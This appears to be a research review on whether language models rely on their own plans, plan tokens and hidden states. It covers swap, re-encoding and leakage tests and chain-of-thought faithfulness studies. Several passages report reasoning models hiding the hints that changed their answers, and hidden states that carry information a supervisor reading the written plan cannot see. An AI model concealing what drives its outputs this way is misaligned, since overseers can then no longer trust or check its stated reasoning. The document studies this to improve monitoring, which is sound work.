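The uninformative tokens produced 0.6 points of the 7B model's 2.9-point gain and 1.5 points of the 13B model's 3.2-point gain. For Phi 1.5, they produced nearly the whole gain. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would have credited all of it to planning. Pause tokens placed only after the question didn't help the 7B model (34.5%), so the position of the extra tokens matters too.

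The learned code beat the control in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and dataset, which is better evidence that plan tokens help through their content than any single gap. The gaps are small. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school problems in its test set, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone.

The results also depend on how many tokens precede each step. For the 7B model on GSM8K, the learned code scored 40.0% with two tokens, 38.8% with six and 38.2% with ten, while the control scored 37.9%, 38.5% and 38.3%. (The paper's main results give 40.0% rather than 38.8% for six tokens.) Two informative tokens did better than ten uninformative ones, which extra computation can't explain. But with equal numbers of tokens, the learned code's advantage fell from 2.1 points at two tokens to 0.3 at six, and disappeared at ten. Chance could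 account for much of this pattern.

### Readable tokens that made answers worse

The arithmetic tokens are the easiest for a person to read, but they did worst on the 13B model. Accuracy with them was 41.9% on GSM8K, 4.6% on MATH (competition problems) and 35.8% on AQUA (algebra questions), compared with 47.9%, 7.9% and 42.5% for the control. Even the model with no tokens did better than the one with arithmetic tokens on all three.

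A lack of computation is unlikely to explain a loss this large. The model may have made mistakes by faithfully following wrong tokens. If it predicts "addition" where the problem needs multiplication, a model that follows the token will do worse than one that ignores it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the labels are crude, since doubling a number can be an addition or a multiplication, and competition problems go well beyond the four operations. Something may also have gone wrong in that training run, since the 7B model with arithmetic tokens slightly outperformed the control on two of the three datasets. The accuracies don't show which of these happened.

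### Learning to predict the token

The control leaves open another explanation for the gains. During training, the model must predict each plan token before it writes the step, so the loss includes the term $-\log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}, r_{<i})$, where $x$ is the problem, $t_i$ is the token for step $i$ and $r_{<i}$ are the earlier steps. To predict "subtraction", the model must work out what the next step requires before writing any of it. Predicting a token that never changes doesn't require this. The model could therefore get better at arithmetic by learning to look ahead, without using the plan token once it has produced it.

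Training probably explains a similar gain in models that reason in vectors. Coconut trains a model on written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent tokens, which are hidden states fed back to the model as input. On a set of logic puzzles, a version based on GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while a GPT-2 trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained one model on the same data to answer both with latent tokens and without them. It did equally well both ways, so the 22-point advantage probably came from training on worked reasoning.

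When the researchers cut latent reasoning short on arithmetic problems, however, the models' answers often changed, so the models used at least some of the tokens. Whether a model uses its intermediate tokens can evidently depend on the task, even when the training method is the same.

### Attention to plan tokens

To look for signs that the 7B model uses the plan tokens, Wang and colleagues averaged its attention weights on GSM8K over all layers and attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention in each layer). The learned-code tokens received an average weight of 0.0070, compared with 0.0043 for ordinary tokens. The uninformative tokens received 0.0009, about a fifth of the weight on ordinary tokens in the same model. One head attended strongly to the informative tokens throughout the solution.

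This shows that the trained models treated the two kinds of token differently, but not that their output depended on which token was present. The attention weights determine only how much of each position's value vector the model adds. If the tokens for addition and subtraction had the same value vector, a large weight would add the same thing for either token, and swapping them would change nothing. A small weight on a large value vector can also have a big effect, and later layers can cancel what earlier layers add.

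*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) provides a test of whether attention to a plan is evidence that the plan helps. The experiment used LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts with fully masked text and fills in the words over many passes. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote LLaDA a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem. On the first pass, the plan drew 1.8 times its proportional share of attention, but random tokens in the same place also drew more than their share. Plans with a wrong strategy drew more attention than random tokens, even though the wrong plans cut accuracy by 16 points and the random tokens slightly raised it.

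The study's error analysis has a similar weakness because it compared the learned code with a model that had no extra tokens. Calculation errors on GSM8K fell from 8.0% in that model to 6.1% with the learned code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens may have added computing capacity or carried information about the calculation. Running the same analysis on the control would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

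### The missing swap

Wang and colleagues did not test whether replacing one plan token with another during generation changes the next step. For example, if the model produced the multiplication token for a problem about three bags of four apples, an experimenter could replace it with the addition token, keep everything before it the same, and let the model continue. If each step has several special tokens, the experimenter would have to replace them all together.

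If the model now writes "4 + 4 + 4 = 12", the token controls the kind of step. If it writes "3 + 4 = 7", the answer is wrong, but the model has still followed the token, so scoring only the final answer would miss the dependence. If it writes "3 × 4 = 12" as before, the token's content didn't determine the step. If such a model still outperforms the control, the benefit probably came from learning to predict the tokens. If the model writes nonsense, the swap has disrupted its output without making it follow the new token.

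One swap isn't enough, because some problems allow only one sensible operation. The experiment should include many steps where either token leads to a reasonable continuation. Clusters and learned codes have no names, but the original labelling procedure can check whether the next step matches the new token. As with an edited outline, the effect is the rise in the share of next steps that match the new token. The labelling model must not see the plan token, because it could influence the label.

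A large effect would show that the model depends on the plan tokens, but not that following them caused its higher accuracy. To estimate how much following them contributed, the experimenter could give the same trained model randomly chosen plan tokens and measure how much of its accuracy advantage over the control disappears.

### Experiments that change the content

The nearest equivalent for plans written in words is St Sauver's comparison of different texts used in place of the plan. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K.

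| Text supplied with the problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.6 |
| Random tokens | 78.2 |
| The plan with its words shuffled | 80.0 |
| The plan | 86.9 |
| The plan with wrong numbers | 74.5 |
| A plan for another problem | 71.0 |
| A plan with a wrong strategy | 59.3 |

Random tokens account for 2.6 of the 11.3 points gained with a plan, and most of the rest depends on what the plan says. Doubling the number of passes without a plan added only 3.7 points. The plan's numbers clearly mattered, since replacing them with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with the original plan. St Sauver concludes that the model follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers, because accuracy with wrong numbers was only 1.1 points below the result with no plan, but the original plan is the better comparison.

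These scores show that the plans' content affected the answers, but they don't directly show that the model's working followed the altered plans. St Sauver classified by hand 169 failures that occurred with the original plans and found none in which the model had ignored its plan.

*Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses special tokens to mark whether the next step recalls a fact or reasons from one. Shuffling these labels in the training data lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 82.3% to 79.8% and Llama 2 7B's from 73.4% to 66.8%. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 scored 78.3% with no tokens, 79.5% with shuffled ones and 82.3% with correct ones, so the extra token positions alone may explain about a third of the gain. But Llama 2 scored lower with shuffled tokens (65.1%) than with none (68.2%). Random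 labels are a harsher control than a repeated token, because the model is trained to predict labels that have no pattern. Changing the training labels also can't show whether the gain comes from following the tokens or from learning to predict them.

In *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), a model writes up to 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 invented symbols instead of reasoning in words. During part of the training, the model can use these symbols to produce its answer, but not the written reasoning they replace. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 90.6% of a set of competition problems. When the researchers scrambled the order of the symbols, it solved 82.8%, about the same as the original model (82.4%). Scrambling changed neither the symbols nor their number, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain. However, the experiment doesn't show what any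 symbol means, and the unfamiliar order may itself have disrupted the model.

The same paper found that pause tokens lowered accuracy to 78.6%. This is weaker evidence against the computation explanation than it appears, because the symbols received much more elaborate training than the pause tokens did.

Swapping latent tokens has given conflicting results. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, exchanged them between multiple-choice questions. Accuracy for a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, while exchanging written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The researchers had trained the models on logic puzzles and tested them on general knowledge, so the latent tokens may have had little to contribute. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly found that, for each of four models that reason about images,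 at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly the same.

By contrast, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that answers to short sequential problems depended strongly on the latent tokens. The researchers paired problems that had the same final input but different intermediate results, and copied internal states from one to the other. Copying the states at the marker that opens latent reasoning changed the model's answer to that of the source problem in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent token and 71.5% at the second, but had fallen to 0.5% by the fifth. An experiment that swapped only the last tokens would therefore have missed the dependence.

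To show that a plan was transferred, changed answers also have to match the donor's answers often enough. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes its transplants of whole latent sequences as effective "plan transfer", but only 2.5% of the answers flipped.

Newer plan-token systems would suit the missing swap well. *iCLP* (2025) puts six learned tokens before each written step, and *CIRF* (2026) replaces written steps with learned codes, one of which mostly stands for addition and another for subtraction. Both papers evaluate the tokens by accuracy and by which steps or problems they group together, but neither swaps one token for another. In more than 70% of examples, CIRF's codes were enough for a correct answer without written intermediate results. A code for addition doesn't specify which numbers to add, so the model must get them from the question or from hidden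 states that the visible code doesn't describe.

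## Completeness: what hidden states carry that the written plan omits

The essay for the car-park owner opposed closing the high street, although its outline listed three neutral topics. An essay can follow its outline, and change with every edit to it, while its verdict comes from somewhere else. The hidden states at the outline's positions are an obvious place to look for the source of the verdict, but the model computes them entirely from the request and the outline, which limits what they could contain.

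### What the hidden states can add

Let $X$ be the request, $P$ the outline, $h_P$ the hidden states at the outline's positions, and $D$ a decision about the essay, such as its verdict. Anyone with the model, the request and the outline could recompute $h_P$ exactly. Someone who already has both texts therefore gains no information about the verdict from the states:

$$I(D;h_P\mid X,P)=0$$

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the average number of bits by which $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$ for someone who already has $C$.

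A supervisor who reads only the outline is in a different position, and could learn something from the states:

$$0\le I(D;h_P\mid P)\le I(D;X\mid P)$$

The upper limit holds because the hidden states are computed from the request and the outline, so they cannot carry more information about the verdict than those two texts do. Suppose half the requests mention a car park and half a café, they all lead to the same outline, and the verdict always suits the client. The outline then leaves one bit of uncertainty about the verdict, and the request removes it. The states may remove all, part or none of it. Completeness therefore depends on what information the states add to the outline's words, and on whether the model uses that information.

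The formulas measure information without accounting for how hard it is to extract. A reader may have to think about what a car-park owner wants to infer the verdict from the request, while the hidden states may already contain the result in a form a linear probe can read. A probe can therefore outperform a weak reader of the text even if the text contains the same information.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much a comparison between hidden states and text depends on the classifier applied to the text. The experiment used a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. From the states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of an answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, meaning it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 76% of the time. A classifier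 based on word frequencies in the same text reached only 0.641. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-frequency classifier did, and across questions the hidden-state probe did not outperform every text-based classifier. The hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared.

A probe of an outline's states therefore has to beat the strongest available reader of the outline's words, and not just a simple classifier.

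### Re-encoding, swapping and resampling

In a re-encoding test, the model writes the outline as usual. The experimenter then deletes the cached keys and values at the outline's positions and has the model recompute them from the outline's words, without the request. The model writes one set of essays from the original states and another from the recomputed ones. It must not have access to the request in either case, or it could get the verdict directly from there. If only the essays written from the original states suit the client, those states carried the verdict.

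A general drop in quality would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have seen an outline without a request during training, and the unfamiliar states could disrupt its writing. Putting a neutral request of the same length before the outline would reduce this problem.

If the verdict survives re-encoding, the outline's words may have conveyed it in a way people miss. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens a model has written can function differently for the model than a person reading them would expect. For example, this model may put access last only when it is going to oppose a closure. Alternatively, the model may oppose every closure regardless of the outline.

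Cache swapping keeps the outline's words the same and exchanges their states between two requests. The car-park and café requests already served as an example of this kind of patching, but running all four combinations gives more information. The percentages here are invented:

| Request the model can see | Source of the outline's states | Essays that favour closure |
|---|---|---|
| Car park | Car-park run | 10% |
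| Car park | Café run | 30% |
| Café | Car-park run | 70% |
| Café | Café run | 90% |

Swapping the hidden states changes the share by 20 percentage points, and swapping the visible request changes it by 60. Most of the verdict's dependence on the client would therefore bypass the outline's positions.

A large effect of the states wouldn't show that they contain a verdict, because they may contain only the fact that the client owns a café, from which the model works out the verdict as it writes. The outline is incomplete either way, but only a stored verdict is a hidden plan. In practice, the two requests must also have the same number of tokens, because cached keys depend on position, and the experimenter may have to force an outline that one of the requests would rarely produce.

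Resampling requires no access to the model's internals. The experimenter generates many essays from the same request and outline and checks whether they agree on decisions the outline never mentions. Suppose 19 of 20 essays for the car-park owner oppose the closure, and 19 of 20 for the café owner support it. With $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

$$I(D;X\mid P)=H(D\mid P)-H(D\mid X,P)\approx 1-0.29=0.71$$

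The request thus supplies about 0.71 bits of information about the verdict that the outline's words do not. This figure doesn't show whether that information came from the hidden states or from the request itself. Agreement among the essays for a single client would be even weaker evidence, because a model that opposed every closure would also produce it. If the 20 essays for one client split evenly, neither the request nor the outline had settled the verdict, and it probably depended on the random choice of words as the model wrote.

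The studies below run these tests on summaries, worked solutions, upcoming paragraphs and rhymes, all of which differ from outlines in some important way. None of them tests an outline that a model wrote for its own text.

### Summaries that contain more than their words

Kontonis and colleagues ran a form of the re-encoding test. In the training data for their summarising models, a block of reasoning averages about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194. The model computes the summary's keys and values while the block is still in the context, and the software keeps them after deleting the block. They can therefore contain information that is missing from the remaining text. An outline's states can't contain such information as long as the request remains in the context.

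In the comparison, the model wrote each summary in the same way, but the software then discarded the whole cache and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone. This changed the stored vectors but not the text. On 30 competition problems, a model based on Qwen3-8B was correct in 66.1% of attempts with the original vectors and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. The second figure comes from only 8 attempts per problem, compared with 64 for the first, but its standard error is about 3 points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

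Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry a good deal of information from the deleted blocks. However, the model was trained only with vectors computed while the block was visible, so part of the loss may occur because the recomputed vectors differ from those it was trained on. Training a copy of the model on recomputed vectors would show how much of the loss remains.

A second experiment tested what the vectors contain. The researchers inserted a random five-digit code into one block of a real reasoning trace and trained a probe to read the digits from the stored vectors of a summary whose text had nothing to do with the code. They probed three summaries. The summary of the block with the code had direct access to that block (the direct probe). The next summary was written after the software had deleted the block, so the code could reach it only through the earlier summary's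 vectors (the masked probe). A summary from before the block served as a control. The table gives the share of digits that the probe identified correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

| Summary | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code | 10% | 10% |
| Of the block with the code (direct) | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Of the next block (masked) | 26.7% | 23.0% |

At 65% accuracy per digit, the probe would recover the whole five-digit code only about 12% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.652^5\approx0.12$). Even so, the vectors clearly contain much that the words don't. The probe was elaborate, a neural network with two hidden layers, but it is very unlikely to have computed the code from unrelated features, because the digits were random, no code appeared in both the training and test data, and the control stayed at chance.

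In the masked condition, a probe of the fourth layer did barely better than chance (10.8% for the smaller model), while a probe of the last layer reached 26.5%. This fits how the information must travel, since each step from one position to another uses a layer. In a small four-layer model trained on artificial data, the code remained detectable up to seven summaries later. Training improved that model's task performance but left the leak unchanged, so Kontonis and colleagues attribute it to the architecture rather than to anything the model learned.

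If they are right, an outline's states almost certainly contain traces of the request that its words omit, because attention works the same way in outlines. But the code was useless for solving the problem, and the probe doesn't show that the model used it. The recomputation test shows that something in the vectors affected the answers but can't identify what. An outline's states may matter less than the summaries' do, because a model with the request still in its context doesn't need to recover it from the outline's states.

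### Correct answers from chains that end wrongly

Hidden states can also lead to a correct solution when the written text is wrong. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) showed this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to solve GSM8K problems in two ways, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with the answer alone. They then copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into the final position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

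Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of all the problems, at least one copied hidden state led the answer-only run to the correct answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 problems that Llama got wrong with reasoning.

The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because a problem counts as recovered if any patch works. With about 180 reasoning tokens and about 16 layers, each problem has almost 3,000 possible patches. When random vectors of the same length replaced the states behind successful patches, 20.7% of those patches still produced the right answer.

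A copied state may also have prompted the model to reason through the problem again, rather than giving it the solution. After many of the patches, the model ignored the instruction to give only an answer and wrote out full reasoning. It was right 62.5% of the time in those cases, compared with 10.8% when it gave a bare answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning, before most of the calculation, worked best. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this to mean that useful information is concentrated early in the reasoning, but the early states could also mostly be prompting the model to work step by step. Copying a state from a different problem would help distinguish these explanations, because it could transfer the step-by-step approach but not the solution.

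*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) provides some evidence that the states carry more than a manner of answering. Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the patching to 25 tasks. On average, only 17% of the states they tested led Llama to the right answer, and 28% led Qwen to it. For each question, they subtracted half the average of the failed states from the average of the successful ones, then rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt towards the result. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved with written reasoning. Accuracy stayed at 46% when they used the average of these directions over a whole task, although averaging should have preserved a general instruction to reason step by step.

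But the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states. On a true-or-false task, the states that worked for a question are those that made the model say "true" when that was correct. A direction built from them could just push the model towards the right word. The result is more convincing for arithmetic, where the answer could be any number.

These states contain no information beyond the problem and the written reasoning, and the problem alone determines the answer. But they may contain part of the work of solving it. Similarly, an outline's hidden states could include a half-finished argument about the high street that is written in neither the request nor the outline, though a reader could construct it from those two texts.

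### The next paragraph

*ParaScopes* tested whether a model has prepared the content of its next paragraph, using hidden states from the breaks between paragraphs in texts written by Llama 3.2 3B. One method copied the hidden states at a break into a run of the same model with an otherwise empty context and let it write. Another trained a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding of the next paragraph, and a separate decoder turned that embedding into text.

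On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the real paragraph, the copied states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text generated from nothing. Giving the model only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The linear map got at least the general subject area right 76% of the time, but was much worse at recovering details.

When the model could read all of the preceding text and write the paragraph again, it scored 0.82, so the visible text was a better guide to the next paragraph than anything decoded from the states. The experiment shows that the states contain some preparation for the next paragraph, but it can't show that they contain anything a good reader of the text would miss.

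They also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the states just after the prompt. A larger model had extracted the reference outlines from the finished texts, so they weren't plans the small model had written for itself. The decoded outlines matched these at least moderately well on subject in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal detail. The subject matches are unremarkable because the prompt already names the subject. The weak match on details suggests that a small model determines little of a text's content in advance, although the linear map used for decoding may also have missed information stored in another form.

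Gemma 2 9B seems to have prepared each paragraph only on reaching it. When the researchers decoded its hidden states around a change of topic between two paragraphs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. A model with an outline in its context could work the same way, looking up the next item at each break instead of carrying the whole plan in its hidden states.

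*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used an information measure to compare the hidden states behind a generated token with those from earlier in the context. The most recent of these earlier states shared the most information with the token's states, but older ones still shared some. Like a probe, this measure doesn't show whether the model used the shared information.

### Rhymes and single words

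Experiments on rhyme go further because researchers can change the supposed plan and check the result. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model ended the next line with "rabbit". Internal features for that word were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

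In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for the same ability. They used steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a particular output. To turn a rhyme with "pain" into one with "sick", they took the average state at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", subtracted the average for "pain", multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters or below.

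In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) seem to find the opposite. They examined the hidden states at the line break between a couplet's two lines, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from these states, and did so better in larger models. But replacing the states with those from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect on the rhyme in any model except Gemma-3-27B. That model switched to the other couplet's rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, though the 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts.

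The findings differ mostly because the researchers intervened at different positions. Maar and colleagues chose the most effective position and layer for each model. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, and they found the line-break effect only in Gemma3 27B. They also found that patching the last word worked in the other models, and that steering gave the same pattern of results as patching in the three largest. The choice between steering and patching therefore explains little of the apparent conflict.

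The remaining disagreement is about what to call a plan. The last word of the first line is visible in the text, and its hidden state represents its sound, so steering that state is much like editing the word. A model that retrieved the sound only at the end of the second line would still respond to the steering, even if it had not prepared a rhyme in advance. A line break has no sound, so any rhyme information the model uses there must have been moved there earlier.

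Maar and colleagues do have evidence of preparation that doesn't depend on position. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line were already leading towards the rhyme. Steered lines led towards the new rhyme in the same way. When the researchers steered answers to questions towards a different noun, the models also switched between "a" and "an" to fit the noun before writing it.

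In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a higher standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words before it to make that word fit. A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" next for any capital, so the representation hasn't shaped the words before "Austin".

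One study of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters found planning for upcoming words over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant" before writing "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Smaller models usually wrote "a", but strengthening their features for the planned word often corrected this.

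When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen3 models as they wrote couplets, the rhyme changed, but the new line didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old line did. This conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3, but the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and, in their main comparison, kept steering the model while it chose the last word. Both strongly influence the rhyme and could have hidden a weaker influence from the middle of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line to measure the effect of the middle of the second line by itself.

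Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use an even stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a word as planned only if a feature promotes it in advance and suppressing that feature changes the next word, changes another word before the planned one, and removes the planned word from the text. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met these conditions. On programming problems, it planned some tokens and improvised others, sometimes within the same solution.

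The couplet result comes from a single prompt, and the definition of planning excludes a plan for a sound. The researchers found features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to sounds, but a model that had settled on a rhyme without choosing the word would still count as improvising. Someone who wants to know whether an outline settles a verdict faces a similar choice about what counts as a plan, because the model could be committed to opposing the closure long before it has chosen any arguments.

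### Information that the model doesn't use

The line breaks in Ma and Rui's experiment are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. In most of their models, the hidden state at the line break may encode the rhyme simply because it attends to the word before it.

For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $(a,b)$. The later layers use only $a$, while $b$ is 1 if the essay will support the closure and 0 if it won't. A probe can read the verdict perfectly from $b$, but changing $b$ has no effect on the text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a real case in Pythia-6.9B. During training, the model's hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects before its output did, because the output layer was reading them along a different direction. The model began to express the distinction once the two directions lined up. Information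 that has no effect now may therefore come to affect the output after further training.

Hanna and Ameisen make a related objection to studies that treat successful probing as proof of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

The rhyme experiments suggest that an outline's line breaks and item numbers are a useful place to intervene. They don't describe the essay's content, whereas the states at the words "air and noise" are bound to represent air and noise, so patching those states partly amounts to editing the visible plan. If swapping only the states at the line breaks and item numbers between the car-park and café runs changed the verdict, the model would be relying on information stored there that the reader can't see.

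### Leakage in plan embeddings

Extra information is harder to notice in a plan embedding because there are no words to compare with its contents. Researchers have studied a very similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then use those predictions to identify the species. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues define leakage as information about the final label that the predicted concepts contain but the true concepts do not.

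Suppose a planner reduces its plan for an essay to one number, the probability of a paragraph on air and noise. It outputs 0.9 when the essay will support the closure and 0.8 when it will oppose it. A person reads both as "yes", but the writer can learn to take the verdict from the difference. In the notation of Makonnen and colleagues, $c$ is the true concept, $\hat c$ the predicted one and $y$ the label, which here is the verdict. If both verdicts are equally common, the leakage is

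$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)=1-0=1\text{ bit}$$

Rounding the number to 1 would remove this leak. With several items, however, a planner could still signal the verdict by marking an irrelevant one as present. Leakage does occur with yes-or-no concepts, though to a lesser extent. Showing the writer only the plan wouldn't help, because the leak is in the plan itself.

To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then compare their losses. The same method could compare a classifier given only an outline's words with one given the words and the hidden states. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage, but some were negative, though true leakage cannot be. A small positive estimate is therefore weak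 evidence of a leak.

Leakage can also interfere with editing. If a user changes the 0.9 to 0 to remove the paragraph on air and noise, the edit also erases the signal for the essay's verdict, and the verdict may reverse.

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this need not happen. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. The paper considers leakage benign if the representation keeps the missing information in a part that edits don't change. For example, a planner could have one number for air and noise and another for the verdict, so changing the first would leave the second intact.

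Even with separate parts, the model might ignore the one that people edit. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training loss that penalises wrong labels when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The model learns to rely on the editable part for whatever that part can provide. In a bird identification experiment, one model had 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled values that could leak any information. With the extra loss, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and it responded well to corrections. Some leaky models trained without this loss hardly improved when given the correct concepts.

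The experiments support a narrower conclusion than a user of plans might want, because every edit supplied the true value of a concept and so agreed with the picture of the bird. A person who replaces air and noise with the cost of paving is asking for something the planner did not intend, and a model that accepts corrections may not accept that change. Benign leakage also does little for a supervisor who reads plans without editing them. The 22 concepts could all be accurate and respond perfectly to correction while the verdict depended on the other 500 values.

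## Parallels with chain-of-thought faithfulness and their limits

Most research on whether a model uses the text it has written for itself concerns chains of thought rather than plans. In both cases, the model writes intermediate text, keeps it in the context along with the original request, and then produces the final output. The same tests therefore work fairly well for plans, but they often need different standards for passing.

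### Planted hints and damaged reasoning

Two kinds of test from 2023 still shape the field. In one, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) added hints to prompts to favour one answer, for example by attributing it to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted answer, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the hint.

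The car park in the high-street request works like such a hint, because it changes the essay's verdict and the outline doesn't mention it. Hint tests therefore examine completeness, but they apply a stricter standard than a plan has to meet. If the outline ended with "conclusion: keep the street open to cars", it would be complete about the verdict, because a reader would know what the essay was going to advise. It would still fail a hint test, which requires the model to disclose what led it to the verdict.

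In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the prompt. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer questions from eight multiple-choice collections, then cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and the first model continued from there. The order of the collections, by how much the reasoning affected the answer, was almost the same.

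These tests check for dependence, but less strictly than an edit test does, because any change in the answer counts. They can't distinguish a model that ignored a mistake from one that noticed it and corrected it in the next sentence, since both give the original answer.

Truncation is harder to apply to plans than to chains of thought. Cutting a chain of thought short doesn't change the question's correct answer, so if the model's answer stays the same, this suggests that the missing reasoning had no effect on it. Removing an item from an outline, by contrast, changes what the essay is supposed to cover. If the essay covers that item anyway, the model has departed from the plan it was given.

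Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the reasoning carried hidden information. They had a model that had not seen the question paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Paraphrasing would be a useful check on outlines because it could reveal a verdict encoded in the choice of words. It would miss anything in the hidden states, since the model being tested computes new states for the paraphrase with the request still in its context. The test is also informative only where reasoning affects accuracy. On the easiest science questions, the tested model scored 96% both with and without reasoning, so an unchanged score after paraphrasing means little there.

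Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same kinds of test in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* and found that answers depended more on the reasoning when the model split the question into subquestions. Generated text might likewise depend more on a plan that consists of questions.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports the best-known hint tests on these models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

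In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer, then examined the 10,276 cases in which a written hint apparently made the model switch. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted very little of this variation.

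DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's tests, almost twice its earlier result, but these figures don't show that models have become more open about hints since 2025. Young suggests that the hints were blunter, the judge used a broader criterion, and the model itself may have changed.

The scoring method matters just as much. Young's overall rate was 69.7% when Claude judged the reasoning, but 82.6% when a keyword search came first and a panel of models judged only the unclear cases. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. An evaluator who searches an essay for "paving" likewise mistakes a mention of the word for evidence that the essay followed the plan.

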